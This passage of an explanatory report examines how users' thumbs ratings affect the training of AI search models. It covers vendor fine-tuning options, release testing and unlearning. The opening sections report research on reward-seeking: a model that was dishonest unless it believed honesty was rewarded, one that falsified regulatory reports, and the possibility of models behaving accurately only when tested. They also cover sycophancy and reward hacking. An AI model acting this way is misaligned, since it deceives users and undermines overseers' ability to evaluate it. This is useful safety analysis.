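The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any documents, so its honesty depended heavily on believing that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions also tended to side with the grader more than the early ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, describes a similar effect in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

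In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two projects used different models and training runs, so the negative result doesn't refute the first one, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. In a toy model described in *Physics of RL*, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 training steps all concern ferries, a habit that works only for ferries has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If the steps cover 100 subjects equally, that habit has 100 chances,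 while the habit of guessing what the grader wants still has 10,000.

None of this work trained models on real users' thumbs ratings, so applying its findings to those ratings is an inference. A search model that had learned to get high scores from its grader might check the date on a timetable only when the question looked like a test of accuracy. Penalizing the mistakes a team catches may not stop this behavior, because the model could learn more about what the grader notices.

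The filtering in the booking experiment had a similar weakness, since it removed the obvious lie but left room for a subtler tactic. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this problem. When a monitor detects cheating during training, the method confines the resulting weight changes to a separate set of weights, which the engineers delete afterwards. Deleting them could also remove kinds of cheating the monitor missed. So far the researchers have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

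### How far the ratings are to blame

Several of these failures would probably have happened without user ratings. Meta's main reward models learned from trained annotators' choices, and the o3 run focused on capabilities rather than pleasing users. Any imperfect score can be too high for some outputs, and with enough training the model will learn to produce them.

Feedback from users also catches real faults. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback helped expose the GPT-4o problem within days, after the company's own tests had missed it. At Meta, live conversations helped the team find replies that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and its fixes cut the rate of such loops by 57.8%. But the team found these loops by looking for very long replies, so this example supports studying real use,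 not thumbs ratings in particular.

Arguably, OpenAI also used the ratings badly. It gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked, did not test separately for sycophancy before launch, and trusted a favourable A/B test over its testers' doubts. Giving those exchanges less weight and testing independently for sycophancy might have prevented the launch.

Using ratings better can't remove every weakness. Users often rate an answer before they know whether it is true, and the data includes their preference for answers that agree with them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, but may have a lot about the user. That makes it easier to exploit user ratings by tailoring answers to each person, and the 2% result suggests that even a small number of bad incentives can matter.

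The case for ratings is therefore strongest when a thumbs-down prompts somebody to investigate, and weakest when a thumbs-up directly raises a reward. If a ferry user complains about a correct answer, a reviewer spends a few minutes checking the timetable. If another user praises an answer that wrongly lists a Sunday ferry, and the company trains on that praise, the model becomes slightly more likely to give the next person who asks the same wrong information.

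## What a product team can and cannot control

Many companies with a search product don't develop the language model behind it, so the effect of their users' ratings depends on how much access they have to that model. There are four common arrangements:

| The team | Can its users' ratings change weights? | What it controls | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls another company's model | Only in smaller models of its own, not in the one that writes the answers | The index of sources, ranking, instructions and the choice among answers | How the vendor trained the model and how long it will stay available |
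| Uses a vendor's tuning service | Yes, in a private version of the vendor's model | Also the training examples or scoring rule, and a few settings | The vendor's training software, and its continued support for tuning |
| Trains an open-weight model | Yes | Also the loss, the training procedure and the saved weights | Whatever the original developer did before publishing the weights |
| Developed the model | Yes | Every stage of training | That its raters and tests measure what it cares about |

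### Calling another company's model

A travel company might build its ferry search on a vendor's model that it reaches through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are part of the travel company's product, so the ratings go into its log, and the vendor doesn't receive them unless the company passes them on. The vendor may also give the company no way to train the model on them. In spring 2026, Anthropic did not offer fine-tuning through the Claude API, although it invited interested customers to ask.

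The travel company can still use the ratings to train its own small models, such as one that orders the retrieved pages or picks the best of several answers. These models change what users see but not the vendor's weights.

The vendor also decides when to retire the model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers normally get at least six months' notice for a generally available model but may get only two weeks for a preview version. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire several older models, including the search version of GPT-4o, a preview model that shut down on July 23. A company using that model had three months to switch, and its logged ratings were then for a model it no longer ran. OpenAI also scheduled its platform for storing and running tests to close on November 30, along with its saved prompts, so a team should keep its test questions and instructions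 in its own files.

### Tuning services in late 2026

With a tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the vendor does the training. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the service trains a private copy of the base model that only the customer can use. Ratings from the ferry search would change only that copy.

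OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning, and in July it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models stop working when their base model shuts down. For GPT-4.1 that is January 14, so a version trained on the last day would run for about a week. The closure also covers the service described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, where the customer writes a grader that scores each answer.

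Other vendors still offer both kinds of training. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes training on up to 10 million preference pairs. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists DPO for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini. In May 2026, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of private preview but still restricted who could use it.

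Amazon's service uses GRPO. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* says that customers can train one of three models on questions from their own logs and score the answers with their own code or an AI judge. That code could in principle include a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although AWS advises customers to keep scoring fast and limit calls to outside services. AWS also suggests measuring rewards before training. If they are always zero, the model needs supervised fine-tuning first, and if they are above 95%, reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary. In both cases, most groups of answers would have identical scores, which GRPO cannot learn from.

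Customers control only a few settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* lists the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter, a multiplier for the learning rate, and β, which has the same role as in DPO. Google recommends a β between 0.01 and 0.5, and the model learns nothing if β is 0.

The measurements the service reports can matter as much as the settings. For preference tuning, Google's service automatically records only the preference loss on the training examples and, if the customer supplies them, on validation examples. That loss can fall while the chosen answers become less likely, so a customer watching the chart could miss the problem. But Google also saves intermediate versions of the model, so the team can ask each one the ferry question and read the answers.

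OpenAI tests each tuned model for 13 kinds of harmful content and blocks it if too many examples fail in any one category. The categories listed in OpenAI's guide to preference tuning include violence, hate and self-harm, but not factual accuracy or sycophancy, so a model that gives made-up ferry times could pass.

### Training an open-weight model

Anybody can download an open-weight model and train it, and some companies rent out the hardware and software for this. One such service, Tinker from Thinking Machines, became generally available in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Tinker runs a customer's simple script across many graphics cards, saves the model periodically, and lets the customer send the model test questions during training. The customer writes the loss function and training procedure and can download the trained weights, but Tinker trains only adapters, not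 the full model. Thinking Machines' *Learning from Preferences* includes examples of DPO and of the longer route through a reward model and reinforcement learning.

A team with more control has to notice more details. The DPO recipe from Fireworks AI, another training company, skips a preference pair when either side is longer than a set limit, and drops any descriptions of the tools available to the model. A search team's examples include whole web pages, so the recipe could be most likely to skip the pairs with the most evidence. The team should count how many pairs the software used.

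No vendor can withdraw weights that a team has downloaded, so the team can keep the version from before the model was trained on its ratings and return to it years later. But the team still depends on the original developer's training. If that training taught the model to flatter users, the team's version starts with the same tendency, and the team may not know where it came from.

### What the developer controls

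The model's developer can change any stage of training but can't train directly on the result it wants. Nie and colleagues wanted people to use Meta's AI characters more, but they had to train on reward models' scores and could only find out whether this worked by giving each new model to users. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement. The other did not, even though the developers had full access to the data, the weights and the product.

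### Fixes that leave the weights alone

Answer A came from an index that contained only last winter's ferry timetable. The quickest fix is to fetch the ferry company's page again, which can correct the next answer. Training could take days or weeks and might only teach the model to guess "no". Fetching the page is also easier to reverse. When Sunday sailings resume in summer, the product can fetch the next timetable, but a model trained to guess "no" would keep doing so.

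If the index already has both timetables, the problem may be the ranking. Engineers can give recent pages more weight for questions about schedules and prices, where age matters, but not for questions about the island's history. They can test the change before the language model writes anything, by checking how often the current page appears in the results.

Instructions are useful for fixing faults that affect many answers in the same way, such as a missing date or a "yes" that doesn't appear until the third paragraph. The team can add or withdraw them with immediate effect. But a tuned model can be sensitive to its instructions, and Microsoft advises customers to use the same ones in the product as in training. A team that tunes its model may therefore find its instructions harder to change later.

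Choosing among several answers helps when the model has the right page but sometimes misreads it, but not when every answer relies on the same outdated page. If the model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, at least one of four answers will be right 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.3⁴ is 0.992. The product team then needs a way to identify a correct answer, such as checking each one against the timetable. The team must also pay to generate four answers for every one it shows.

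Memory can deal with complaints that concern one person. A user who always travels with a bicycle could ask the product to remember that, and later answers about ferries would mention bicycle spaces. Memory should store preferences like this but not the user's beliefs about the timetable, because a note that the user "thinks the ferry runs on Sundays" could make the model more likely to agree. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

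| Cause of the thumbs-down | Cheapest fix |
|---|---|
| The index has only an old timetable | Fetch the page again, and check it more often when the season changes |
| The index has both timetables, but the old one ranks first | Give more weight to recent pages for questions about schedules |
| The ferry company hasn't published a new timetable | Instruct the model to give the page's date and suggest checking |
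| The answer is too long | Change the instructions |
| The model sometimes misreads the right page | Write several answers and check them against the page |
| The answer ignores something the user always needs | Save it in memory, with the user's permission |
| The answer loaded slowly | Make the product faster |
| The answer was correct but unwelcome | Leave the facts alone, and perhaps mention the Saturday boat |
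| The model ignores dates despite good pages and clear instructions | Train on checked preference pairs |

Training can also be useful in cases outside the table's last row. Wang and colleagues compared their training system, which turns written complaints into rules, with systems that stored past feedback and looked it up when needed. Training did better across several kinds of task. They argue that user logs are mostly useful for showing how to do something, such as write for non-specialists, while memory systems mostly store facts. By that reasoning, a team would put ferry times in the index and might train the model to check dates.

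### A release procedure

A team should test any change that could affect many answers, including new instructions or a switch to a vendor's newer model. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. A reasonable procedure has six steps.

1. **Set test questions aside before training.** The team stores each question with its retrieved pages, so that a change in the index doesn't change the test. It removes close copies of training questions, and includes subjects nobody complained about, such as trains that do run on Sundays.
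2. **Test accuracy and sycophancy, with pass marks that can stop the release.** When OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress.
3. **Compare the new version with the old one.** Reviewers see both answers to the same question without knowing which version wrote which. Nie and colleagues always asked annotators whether a reply refused a request it should have answered, and whether it repeated a stock phrase.
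4. **Let experienced testers use the model freely.** They need the authority to delay a release when something seems wrong, even if they can't put a number on it.
5. **Run a small A/B test.** Before it starts, the team writes down the main measure, the length of the test, and what would end it early.
6. **Keep the old version ready.** This means the weights, the instructions and the search settings together, because old weights with new instructions are a combination that nobody has tested.

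The rules for ending an A/B test matter because results fluctuate by chance. If a team compares two identical models and checks the results up to ten times, planning to stop as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% test for significance, it has about a 19% chance of finding a false difference. It can keep that chance to about 5% by checking only once, at the end, or by requiring significance at about the 1% level at each of the ten checks.

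The team needs a separate rule for harm, so that it can stop a test early if wrong answers are making users miss boats. It could check 200 of the new model's answers every day and stop if seven or more contain a serious error. If the normal error rate is 1%, a week of checks would stop a sound model about 3% of the time. If the rate had risen to 5%, the rule would have an 88% chance of catching it on the first day. Otherwise, the test should last at least a week, because a user who asks about the Sunday ferry won't learn whether the answer was right until Sunday.

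The team also has to keep the old version ready. Microsoft keeps the three most recent versions from a tuning job available, but removes a tuned model from service if nobody uses it for 15 days. The team can put it back, though it would be better to discover the removal in a rehearsal than during an emergency. If the vendor has retired the base model, the team can no longer use the old version as a backup.

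### Why rare ratings need large tests

Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets a thumbs-down, and the new model would reduce that by a tenth, from 0.10% to 0.09%. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each version is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 comes from two common choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement when it is real. The bracketed term is 0.0019 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so the test needs about 1.49 million answers from each version.

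With that many answers, the team would expect 1,490 thumbs-down for the old model and 1,341 for the new one. Chance alone typically produces gaps of about 53, so this gap of 149 is only just large enough to detect reliably. A product that answers a million questions a day and sends 1% of them to each version would need 149 days to collect them, and the winter timetable would have expired by then.

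The calculation also assumes that the ratings are independent. One annoyed user may press thumbs-down on five answers in a row, which adds less information than one thumbs-down from each of five users, so the real test would have to be even larger.

A test that measures a more common event needs far fewer answers. If users rephrase their question after 20% of answers and the new model reduces that to 18%, also a fall of a tenth, about 6,000 answers per version are enough. The test would take less than a day, though the team would extend it to a week for other reasons. But rephrasing is an ambiguous signal, so accuracy checked by reviewers is a better main measure for search if the team can afford them.

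Even rare ratings can reveal a large drop in quality. If thumbs-down ratings doubled to 0.2% of answers, a test with about 24,000 answers per version would normally detect the change, and collecting those answers would take under three days at the same rate. In a small A/B test, however, thumbs ratings will usually miss a slight improvement or decline.

### Limits at every level of access

Developers can limit which weights a rating changes by freezing some layers or training only an adapter, but the gradient determines how the trainable weights change. Nobody can identify the weights for one topic, such as ferry timetables, and edit only those.

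A product team also cannot guarantee that a change stays within one topic, because answers about ferries and trains share weights. Wang and colleagues come closest to this with a system that sorts complaints into groups and trains a separate adapter for each group. For each new question, the system finds the most similar group and loads its adapter, leaving the base model unchanged. A correction about ferries then affects only questions that the system matches to the ferry group. But the system can match questions wrongly. It might fail to load the ferry adapter for "How do I get to the island on Sunday?" and might load it for a question about a Sunday train.

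Training also can't guarantee that the model will never repeat a mistake, because it only changes the probabilities of different answers. If the chance of a wrong "Yes" falls from 60% to 1%, about 100 of the next 10,000 people who ask will still get it. Testing can't rule out a repeat either, because the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1% after 300 test answers without an error. A team that needs certainty about a fact has to display it without using the model, for example by showing sailing times directly from the ferry company's data beside the written answer. This prevents the model from introducing errors into the displayed times, though the data itself can still be wrong.

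### Removing a rating after training

A user may ask a company to delete a rating, or a reviewer may discover that it was dishonest. The team can easily delete the rating from the log, but if a training run has already used it, its influence is spread across the reward model and, through that model's scores, across the weights of the model that writes the answers.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from the start. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. Checking this directly would require training such a model for comparison, which is the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

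Current unlearning methods often hide information instead of removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. When the researchers compressed the weights to a 4-bit format, the share rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that the rounding involved in compression undid much of it.

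More durable methods require more computation. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) adds noise to the unlearned model's weights, then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. The resulting model resisted attempts to recover the lost abilities about as well as a model retrained without the data, but took 60 to 80% as much computation as retraining. Both projects tried to remove knowledge or abilities that researchers can test for. A single thumbs-down may have made thousands of answers very slightly less likely, so a company would have no clear way to test whether its effect was gone.

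Some work from 2026 makes removal easier by keeping changes separate from the start. For example, Hu, Ward and colleagues confine the effects of cheating to weights that can be deleted, though they have tested this method only on small models. Separate adapters also help, because deleting one leaves the base model as it was. But deleting an adapter also removes the effects of every other rating that trained it, so the team then has to train a replacement on the remaining ratings.

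In practice, a company that wants to remove a rating's effect from a model has two dependable options. It can retrain without the rating, starting from a version saved before any ratings came in. Ratings enter late in training, so the company only has to repeat the later stages, not pre-training, but the new model will differ in other small ways and needs the full set of release tests. Or the company can roll back to a version older than the rating, which is much faster but loses every improvement made since that version.

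To remove one ordinary rating, a company will probably delete the log entry, leave the rating out of the next scheduled training run, and accept that the current weights keep a trace of it until then. The next model may also contain some of that trace if it starts from the current weights or is trained on conversations that the current model wrote. A customer of a tuning service may not have a next run. After January 6, 2027, a company that wants to remove a rating from a model tuned at OpenAI won't be able to retrain the model there, and will have to go back to an earlier version or stop using it.
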